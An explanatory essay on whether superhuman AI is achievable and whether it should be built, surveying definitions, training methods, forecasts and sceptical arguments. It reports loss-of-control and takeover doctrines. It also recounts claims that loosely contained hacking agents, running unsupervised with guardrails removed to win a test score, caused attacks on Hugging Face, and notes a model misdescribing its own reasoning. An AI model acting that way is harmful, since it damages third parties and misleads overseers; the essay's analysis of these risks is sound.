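# Whether Superhuman AI Is Out of Reach and Whether It Should Be Created

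## What the two questions ask

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), a branch of computing, try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since the field began, around 1950, some researchers have expected machines to reach and then surpass human ability, while others have thought this impossible or very distant. There is a separate disagreement about whether anyone should build such machines if they can.

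People tend to argue about both questions at once, often without defining their main terms. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to identify conclusions and the premises behind them in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long conversations with scientists and executives. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated.

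### Intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence

In this debate, intelligence means how well something performs. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. They examined more than 70 other definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts theirs among the closest to a consensus. Range matters as much as skill, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else has little intelligence in this sense. The definition does not require consciousness. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), likewise requires only that an AI system show "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals".

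Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI, would need unlimited computation. The formula gives "more intelligent than a human" a definite meaning, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such an agent.

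A single score also hides differences between abilities. Müller complains that prominent writers on superintelligence seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional with little discussion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, so a single scale from "below human" to "above human" describes its progress poorly.

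Human-level AI, also commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do. Its definitions also vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several. One requires a system that can perform most economically valuable work, and another requires one that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A much stricter definition requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A system could meet the loosest of these definitions years before the strictest, so two forecasters who disagree about the date of AGI may be forecasting different events. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human as its standard and adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since present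 models already outdo people at many things.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against measuring AI by comparison with humans. It describes human intelligence as a bundle of specialised abilities that evolution happened to favour, and proposes that researchers instead measure how quickly a system learns important new skills. That may well be good advice for research, but it helps less with the social questions, which depend on whether machines can take over what people now do.

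Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. "Superhuman AI" means the same, unless someone names a single task. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from dealing with people to making scientific discoveries. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would have experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are very bad at others, such as holding a conversation in real time. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) also apply the term to AI that meets the much higher standard of surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity.

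### How present systems work

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. Numbers that stand for words or pixels go in, the network multiplies and adds them using adjustable numbers called weights, and other numbers come out. Large networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody sets them by hand. Engineers start with random values, run an example through the network and compute a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed a little. The training program adjusts every weight accordingly:

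new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Gradient descent repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the layout, but they do not write the weights. Müller points out that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the finished system uses.

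In 1998 Bostrom thought that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. Developers now use it to train far larger networks, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a method by its present limits.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming especially well because a computer can often check the answer. A model becomes an agent, in the narrower sense that engineers use, when developers give it tools, such as a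 web browser or a program that runs code, and let it work through many steps without approving each one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, because each weight takes about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures performance on those tasks, and how far it carries over to other work is often disputed.

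Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Gradient descent lowers the loss that engineers wrote down, and reinforcement learning raises a score they chose. Neither guarantees that the system will behave as they hoped in situations that training did not cover.

### Early forecasts

The British mathematician Alan Turing raised both questions when computers could do little. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, without giving a date, that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

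In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and would go on to design better machines than itself. Good thought that building one would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought, and he held that human survival depended on building it early. The dates he predicted passed without such a machine. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found that Good guessed 1978 when writing in 1962. In 1965 Good thought the machine more likely than not to appear within the century, and by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years.

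Sceptics most often quote a forecast by Herbert Simon, an American founder of the field, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The forecast is usually cited to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. It was therefore due to come true by 1980 or 1985, and it did not. A celebrated AI success of the 1980s was a program that configured customers' orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation.

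Muehlhauser thinks Simon's sentence contains less hype than people claim, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those that call for face-to-face service. This is only a partial defence, because Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of was still wrong. Comparative advantage concerns relative productivity, so an employer may give people the work where the machines' lead is smallest even when machines could do all of it.

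Not everyone shared Simon's view. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022.

### Three meanings of "out of reach"

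Someone who calls superhuman AI out of reach may mean that no machine could ever be superintelligent. They may mean only that present methods will not get there, however much data and training compute are used, even if other methods could. Or they may accept that superintelligence is possible but expect it to take many decades. People can make the same three claims about human-level AI, and a person might believe that machines will match people but never greatly exceed them.

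Anyone who believes that no machine can be intelligent must also believe that present methods cannot produce an intelligent machine. The reverse does not follow, and arguing as if it did causes much confusion. If a philosopher showed that the brain is a physical mechanism that some machine could in principle copy, that would refute the claim that no machine can be intelligent, but copying a brain might need technology that nobody will have for two hundred years. If scores on hard benchmarks climbed steeply for three years, anyone who expected slow progress would have to reconsider, but someone who believes that language models have a ceiling could accept every score and still expect the curve to flatten. If it did flatten, that would be evidence about language models, and a different method might appear the following year.

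Simon's failed forecast is some reason to distrust confident predictions of when AI will arrive, including predictions that it will not arrive by a certain date. But it is not evidence that the goal is impossible.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes three claims in consecutive sentences: nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, nobody knows whether they are possible, and if they are, many innovations are still needed. Each claim needs its own evidence.

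### What "desirable" can mean

"Should we build it?" also covers several questions: whether superintelligence should ever exist, whether anyone should build it now given what we know about controlling it, and who should build it and who should control it. A person can welcome superintelligence in principle and still want fifty years of safety research first. Another can think it acceptable if an accountable international body controls it but intolerable if a single company or army does.

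How much the third question matters depends on whether anyone can stay in control. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, so who builds it matters to them more than almost anything else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. If they are right, it makes little difference who built the system. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human work without overturning the economic or political order, so they worry about jobs, manipulation and the concentration of wealth. Amadori and colleagues concede that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge.

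Much of this disagreement is about what will happen. Koçak and colleagues compared the podcast interviews of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across all the interviews, guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, but the finding suggests that evidence could reduce at least some of the disagreement.

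Values still affect some answers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for accepting considerable risk to get superintelligence fairly soon. He argues from a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those already alive. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations could accept all his forecasts and still favor a different date. Bostrom says in a note to the paper's online version that a full answer would have to consider other important factors.

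### Four positions

Answering each question yes or no gives four combinations, and each has defenders. Bostrom thinks superintelligence is reachable and, on balance, worth building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it is reachable and expect it to kill everyone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, but he wants human-level AI and works towards it by other methods. Newport thinks superintelligence is far out of reach and that pursuing it is harmful.

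| | Worth building | Not worth building |
|---|---|---|
| **Within reach** | Bostrom | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| **Out of reach** | LeCun (with language models) | Newport |

The positions fit their cells only roughly. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against building superintelligence with anything like present techniques, so they oppose building it now but not necessarily forever. Newport objects mainly to what companies do while pursuing superhuman AI, so the objection would hold even if the goal were unattainable.

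An argument about one question can also depend on an answer to the other. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the proposal to accept more short-term harm, for example to the climate, in order to develop a superintelligence that would then repair it. The paper rejects the proposal because there is too little reason to think that a superintelligence able to solve major human problems is close. This reason concerns whether superhuman AI is within reach, so good evidence that such a machine was only a few years away would remove the main support for the paper's conclusion.

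## Does building intelligence require understanding it?

Many people who expect human-level AI to take a very long time rely on a simple argument:

1. To build something, people must first understand how it works.
2. People understand intelligence poorly, and their understanding grows slowly.
3. So human-level AI is far off, and superintelligence is further off still.

The conclusion is about timing, so someone can accept it and still think such machines are possible. A good deal of evidence supports the second premise. The first premise is weaker and usually goes unstated.

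### The evidence for slow understanding

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which ever-smarter machines surpass all human abilities. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves granted that it might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. They thought nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that what they called the complexity brake would slow progress towards that understanding. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder.

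The research group AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, identifies three possible routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. But a scan shows how the parts connect, and simulating the system also requires knowing how each part behaves.

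The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, against roughly 86 billion in a human brain, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Thirty years later, no simulation reproduced everything the worm does, partly because the map does not show how strongly the neurons affect one another. This is good evidence that nobody will copy a human brain soon. It is much weaker evidence against building intelligence from scratch, since training a language model does not involve trying to reproduce a nervous system.

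AI Impacts also complains that the case is purely qualitative. We can't tell whether researchers will miss a particular date just from knowing that progress is slow and the goal is distant. Where economists have measured something like the brake, progress has taken more effort but has not stopped. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry still kept doubling chip density for decades.

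Sceptics also point to the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) concludes from this list that no two definitions quite agree. Legg and Hutter concluded nearly the opposite, that many of the definitions differ only in wording, and built their own from the common features. In any case, people bred animals and brewed beer for thousands of years without an agreed definition of life.

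The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, had a more fundamental objection. *Creative Blocks* (Deutsch, 2012) argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. Yet Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in its six decades. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader's discussion of the essay, says this goes too far, since neural networks and other statistical models were already an important advance. Deutsch attributed the failure to a difference between brains and other physical systems that nobody can specify the way programmers specify other functions. A later essay (Deutsch, 2019) identifies the missing ability as creativity. Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose between existing guesses but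 can't produce a new one.

Creativity is hard to specify in a program written by hand. Training partly avoids this difficulty because a scoring program only has to recognise a good answer. A proof checker, for instance, can accept a proof that nobody had thought of. Mukunda reports that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had been unable to solve it since the 1930s, so choosing among their existing guesses is unlikely to have been enough.

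According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch has since accepted a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that would convince him. A future model would have to solve quantum gravity and explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. A famous prize problem cannot test whether a model can choose a problem, since mathematicians have already chosen it.

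In the surveys he answers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares present AI to aeroplanes and human-level AI to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world and kept improving, but no improved aeroplane will reach the Moon. That takes rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for AI, and that on a much larger Earth, chemical rockets might never have been enough.

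Brooks admits that he held his belief first and found the analogy afterwards. The analogy illustrates the claim that known methods cannot reach human level, but is not evidence for it. His point about gravity can also be used against him, since someone who does not know how hard the problem is cannot be confident that it will take a very long time. One reader replied on his site that there is little between the Earth and the Moon, but many useful fragments of a mind between present AI and human-level AI. The reader suggested chemistry as a better comparison, because people once thought organic molecules needed a vital force and then gradually learned to make them.

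In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four mistakes that make even experts overconfident. She thinks people too readily treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, and repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards a Moon landing. People also assume that what is easy for them is easy for machines, but walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess. Researchers mislead themselves by applying words like "understand" and "learn" to machines, and by naming tests after the skills they hope to measure. And they assume that intelligence is all in the brain, although a lot of evidence from psychology and neuroscience suggests that human thought depends on the body and emotions.

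These mistakes help explain why earlier forecasts were too optimistic, and the warning about test names still holds. But they do not show that the goal is far away. People who misjudge what is hard for machines can err in either direction. Mitchell counted holding a conversation among the hardest challenges, and AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of arguments published up to 2019, describes open-ended question answering as a decades-old task that nobody had solved. Language models now do both fluently, and they learned to without anyone first working out a theory of conversation.

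Mitchell also quotes two researchers, four decades apart, who compared their field to alchemy. One of them, Terry Winograd, pointed out in 1977 that the alchemists' practical experience supplied the data for chemistry. Alchemists made useful substances without a sound theory, but they never made the gold that many of them wanted. The comparison suggests that AI researchers can build impressive things without understanding them, but it leaves open whether they can build human-level AI that way.

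### Newport's version

Cal Newport returned to the argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, says that the danger comes from one kind of AI agent. These agents have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails, and few limits on the actions they may carry out. They run without supervision for long periods, sometimes days, and their programmers have set them never to give up. Millions of software developers use ordinary agents, in his view without alarming problems.

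Newport doubts that even these agents can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks language models' abilities are more "jagged and limited" than company announcements suggest. In his follow-up essay the next day, he adds that making the models larger will not be nearly enough. He also rejects the labs' answer that AI will work out the missing steps by programming better versions of itself, calling this an old idea of Silicon Valley futurists that lets people avoid technical details. The complaint about details is fair, but the age of an idea doesn't show that it is false. The follow-up essay also doesn't name the "many, many key technical innovations" he believes are missing, so readers cannot check whether newer systems already have some of them.

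Newport's other main claim is that pursuing superintelligence does harm even if nobody achieves it, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is a series of attacks in summer 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI caused them by running loosely contained agents to get a good score on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the labs carry on like this.

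Newport thinks this harm is entirely avoidable. Many impressive AI systems, such as those that play games or study proteins, have little to do with language models. The labs could also focus on useful products and follow ordinary safety rules. He claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop the dangerous agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue, though he gives no figures.

He had attacked the companies' motives in June, in a New York Times article that the blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that either the companies believe their warnings and should stop work and lobby others to stop, or they do not believe them and are frightening millions of people for money. He finds both possibilities monstrous. Anthropic answered that it would favour slowing down if that were possible, but that it has to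 keep going while less cautious developers do.

He predicts that the harm will fall short of catastrophe partly because he thinks the labs cannot build superintelligence, but his charge of recklessness does not depend on that view.

### Things built without understanding

Evolution is the clearest counterexample to the first premise, because it produced human minds through random variation and selection, without any understanding. Deutsch thinks programmers cannot specify creativity, yet he describes it evolving in this way. In his account, our ancestors benefited from being able to imitate complex behaviour, which meant guessing what the behaviour was for.

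Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so understanding is not strictly necessary. But engineers may still need it to build intelligence in a reasonable time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals with nervous systems. We could also only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so we can infer little from its success here about how likely that success was.

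Early flight is a more practical case. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. In Mukunda's account, his aeroplane fell into the Potomac because the design of his models did not work at full size. The Wrights knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright by constant correction, and they tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. They understood control better than Langley and could quickly find out which wings were better, but they did not need to know how a bird works or have a complete theory of airflow.

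Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI research has followed a similar pattern for 70 years. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but progress later levelled off and general methods that used much more computation overtook these programs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, through search and programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

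Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop trying to build them in. They should build only the methods that can discover them, chiefly search and learning. If he is right, the complexity brake matters much less, because it slows people who are trying to work out what is in a mind, and training discovers this without their having to.

His examples have limits. In chess, Go and speech recognition, people can easily tell a good result from a bad one, which is not true of everything people do. He chose cases where more computation won in the end, and he doesn't estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. The successful methods also took some understanding. People had to invent search algorithms, backpropagation and suitable network layouts, and they built the vision networks on the assumption that an object looks much the same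 wherever it appears in a picture.

Today's models fit this pattern, since training sets their weights and the results can surprise even their makers. In *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, Levy describes an Anthropic engineer who gave the company's model, Claude, a problem that had his team stuck and got a dull answer. He found by trying it that Claude gave a far better answer when told to pretend that it was an AGI designing itself.

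The first premise therefore covers two kinds of knowledge. Developers must know a procedure that produces capable systems and how to tell when it has worked, but they do not need to know how the finished system works. Most of the evidence that understanding advances slowly is about how minds work, so it does little to show that capable systems are far off. Brooks and Newport can still argue that nobody has the right procedure, because present training methods will stop short of human level. That may be true, but it is a claim about those methods, and it can be tested by measuring what the resulting systems can do.

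### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network is doing. Researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists, since they can read every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again. But a single number rarely means anything by itself. A common technique trains a second network to rewrite the numbers as a combination of a few "features" chosen from millions, many of which match something a person can recognise.

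In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, the model brought the bridge into answers about almost anything, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour. In 2025 they traced how a model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school, so a model can reach the right answer but describe its reasoning incorrectly.

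These methods can explain parts of some answers and sometimes reveal things that no test of the output would, but they do not yet give a full account of a large model. In the 2025 work, the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining one answer does not show what the model will do in a very different situation, and failing to find a dangerous tendency does not prove that there is none. In a September 2026 post that Newport quotes, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A method that could reliably read a model's goals would be a large part of such a plan.

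### Is intelligence a quantity?

Another objection is that "more intelligent than a human" makes no sense, because intelligence does not come in amounts. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as with length. Researchers have to show that an attribute has this structure before measuring it, and Michell thought psychologists had skipped that step. An IQ score only shows how far a person is from the average of a reference group. Someone who scores 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70, because nobody has defined "twice" for intelligence.

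Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which but doesn't measure how much harder one is than the next. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

This is a serious problem for some popular forecasts. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager, then extended the trend to predict AGI by 2027. Both claims need a scale of intelligence with equal steps. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, Chiang observes that people who expect an explosion of machine intelligence assume that a single number can usefully describe intelligence.

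But a comparison does not require a quantity. Diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale, whatever the size of the steps between them. Similarly, if a machine outperforms the best person at virtually every cognitive task, it is superintelligent by the definition used here, without any need to add up scores from different tasks. If the machine is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, we can still compare them task by task, but there may be no answer to which is more intelligent overall.

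The objection therefore supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that machines will surpass people unevenly, but it does not show that machines cannot surpass them. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Machines that develop differently need not show the same pattern. Mukunda notes that AI has done best in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and mistakes show up quickly. He expects less from it in cancer research, where experiments on living things can take years.

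### When poor understanding becomes a reason for concern

If developers can build a system without understanding it, poor understanding is not good evidence that the system is out of reach. But engineers also use understanding to find out whether something is safe before people rely on it. They can calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone crosses it, but they mostly have to test a trained model, and they may learn how it behaves in untested situations only after release. People also learned to fly before they could do it safely, and Brooks remarks that the aeroplanes of 1910 now look incredibly dangerous and were really only for daredevils.

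Allen and Greaves argue that a system gets harder to understand as it gets more complicated, an effect they call the complexity brake. If they are right, this should apply to trained networks as well as to brains. More computation can make a model more capable without making it any easier to explain. If that continues, developers will understand a shrinking share of what their systems can do while mistakes become more serious.

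## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or intractable

Brooks and Newport think human-level AI is far away. Other sceptics have tried to prove the stronger claim that no computer could ever have human-level intelligence, or that finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of computation. Such a proof, if sound, would hold no matter how well current models perform.

### Complex systems and missing models

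Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published a book in 2022 arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers objections to it. It has four steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a brain and body that constantly exchange energy and information with their surroundings.
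2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly and approximately.
3. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, however fast it is.

"Complex" is a technical term here for a system that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, and reacts differently in different contexts. A mechanical watch has many parts but is only complicated, because equations can describe what it does. One of Landgrebe and Smith's main examples of a complex system is conversation, in which each remark can change what the speakers intend to say next.

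Although gradient descent can find a model that nobody could write down, Landgrebe and Smith argue that it cannot learn the model needed here from data, because human behaviour is non-ergodic.

### Ergodicity and learning from data

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate cases. For a quantity X that changes with time t:

lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

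The left side is the time average along a single history, and the right side is the expected value across all possible histories. Rolling one die a million times gives practically the same average as rolling a million dice once. In a bottle of water at rest, a single molecule spends equal time in every part of the bottle if you wait long enough, so you could learn about all the molecules by watching one. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the time average never settles.

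Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a person's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across a large crowd, average wealth grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But someone who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $150 and then to $90. The typical growth factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9:

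√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

This is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is more than $13,000, but a person with 50 wins and 50 losses ends with about 52 cents, and only about one person in seven comes out ahead. A few enormous fortunes pull up the average, so it is not a useful guide to most players' own prospects.

The link to AI is through the theory of learning. A supervised learner looks for the function f with the lowest average loss on its n training examples:

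average training loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, with output f(xᵢ) and correct answer yᵢ. Developers want the loss on future cases to be about as low as it is on the training examples. Learning theory can guarantee this only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often in both. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this condition always fails because people and their surroundings keep changing.

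The wealth example doesn't support as much as Landgrebe and Smith need. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely and any computer can simulate it. They anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems also lack regularity, meaning recurring patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. Human behaviour clearly has some recurring patterns, or people could not understand one another. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax, though they add that the models miss some of its fundamental principles.

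They have a stronger argument when they say that success on familiar data does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which neural networks failed to learn to solve simple reasoning problems, although they could represent a correct method. The networks answered new problems perfectly when these came from the same distribution as the training problems, but did no better than chance on problems from a different one. This is a weakness of current training methods. Still, the lack of a guarantee does not prove that a system will fail, and people rely every day on things that nobody can guarantee.

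Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training material. The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem already counts against this prediction as worded, because nobody had a solution to put in the training data. They could reasonably answer that mathematics has fixed rules and conversation does not, but that would leave them with a much narrower claim.

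### Whether changing data defeats people too

People also learn from a limited past and act in a future that may be different, so this limitation alone can't make intelligence impossible. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. So they need to identify something that lets brains do this and that no machine could have.

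They argue, without appealing to a soul, that the mind is a physical process that mathematics cannot capture, and they call this position a strict materialism. It would explain why nobody can write down the equations of a brain, but not why a machine would need those equations to adapt to something new, since brains adapt even though nobody has written down their equations.

People may also be less adaptable than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that human competence depends heavily on the tasks for which people's surroundings and culture have prepared them. People fail at long calculations that are trivial for a computer, and they find conversation easy partly because they grew up surrounded by its patterns. Majumdar argues that "general" intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs and what resources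 the system may use. By that standard, nobody is general without qualification, and an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can sometimes mean that a system no longer counts as general.

The learning formula also describes a system that finishes learning before anyone uses it. A system that kept learning from its own experience would still have no guarantee of success, but people also lack that guarantee when they face something new, such as moving to another country.

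### Simulating a brain

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is Deutsch's argument that a computer could simulate the brain, because the brain is a physical system. The argument depends on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which he proposed in 1985 and which extends the older Church–Turing thesis from calculation to physics. The older thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936, can compute anything that a person could work out by following mechanical rules. Deutsch's principle holds that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers do not strictly satisfy the principle for quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the idea of a universal quantum computer that would. If the principle is true, a suitable computer could do whatever a brain does.

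Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that a simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, and nobody can measure all of this. They also say that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the many courses a brain's life could take, so it would not predict an open environment.

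Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will measure 10²⁶ particles, and the trouble biologists have had with a worm of 302 neurons makes this easy to believe. But they write that their view allows for simulation in principle, because they deny only that anyone can obtain the models in practice. They have therefore argued that nobody will find the right program by modelling a brain, which does not show that a computer running that program would lack intelligence.

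The objection that a simulation follows only a single course seems mistaken to me. A living brain also follows only one course and does not predict an open environment. A simulation that behaved like one possible person living one possible life would already be human-level AI.

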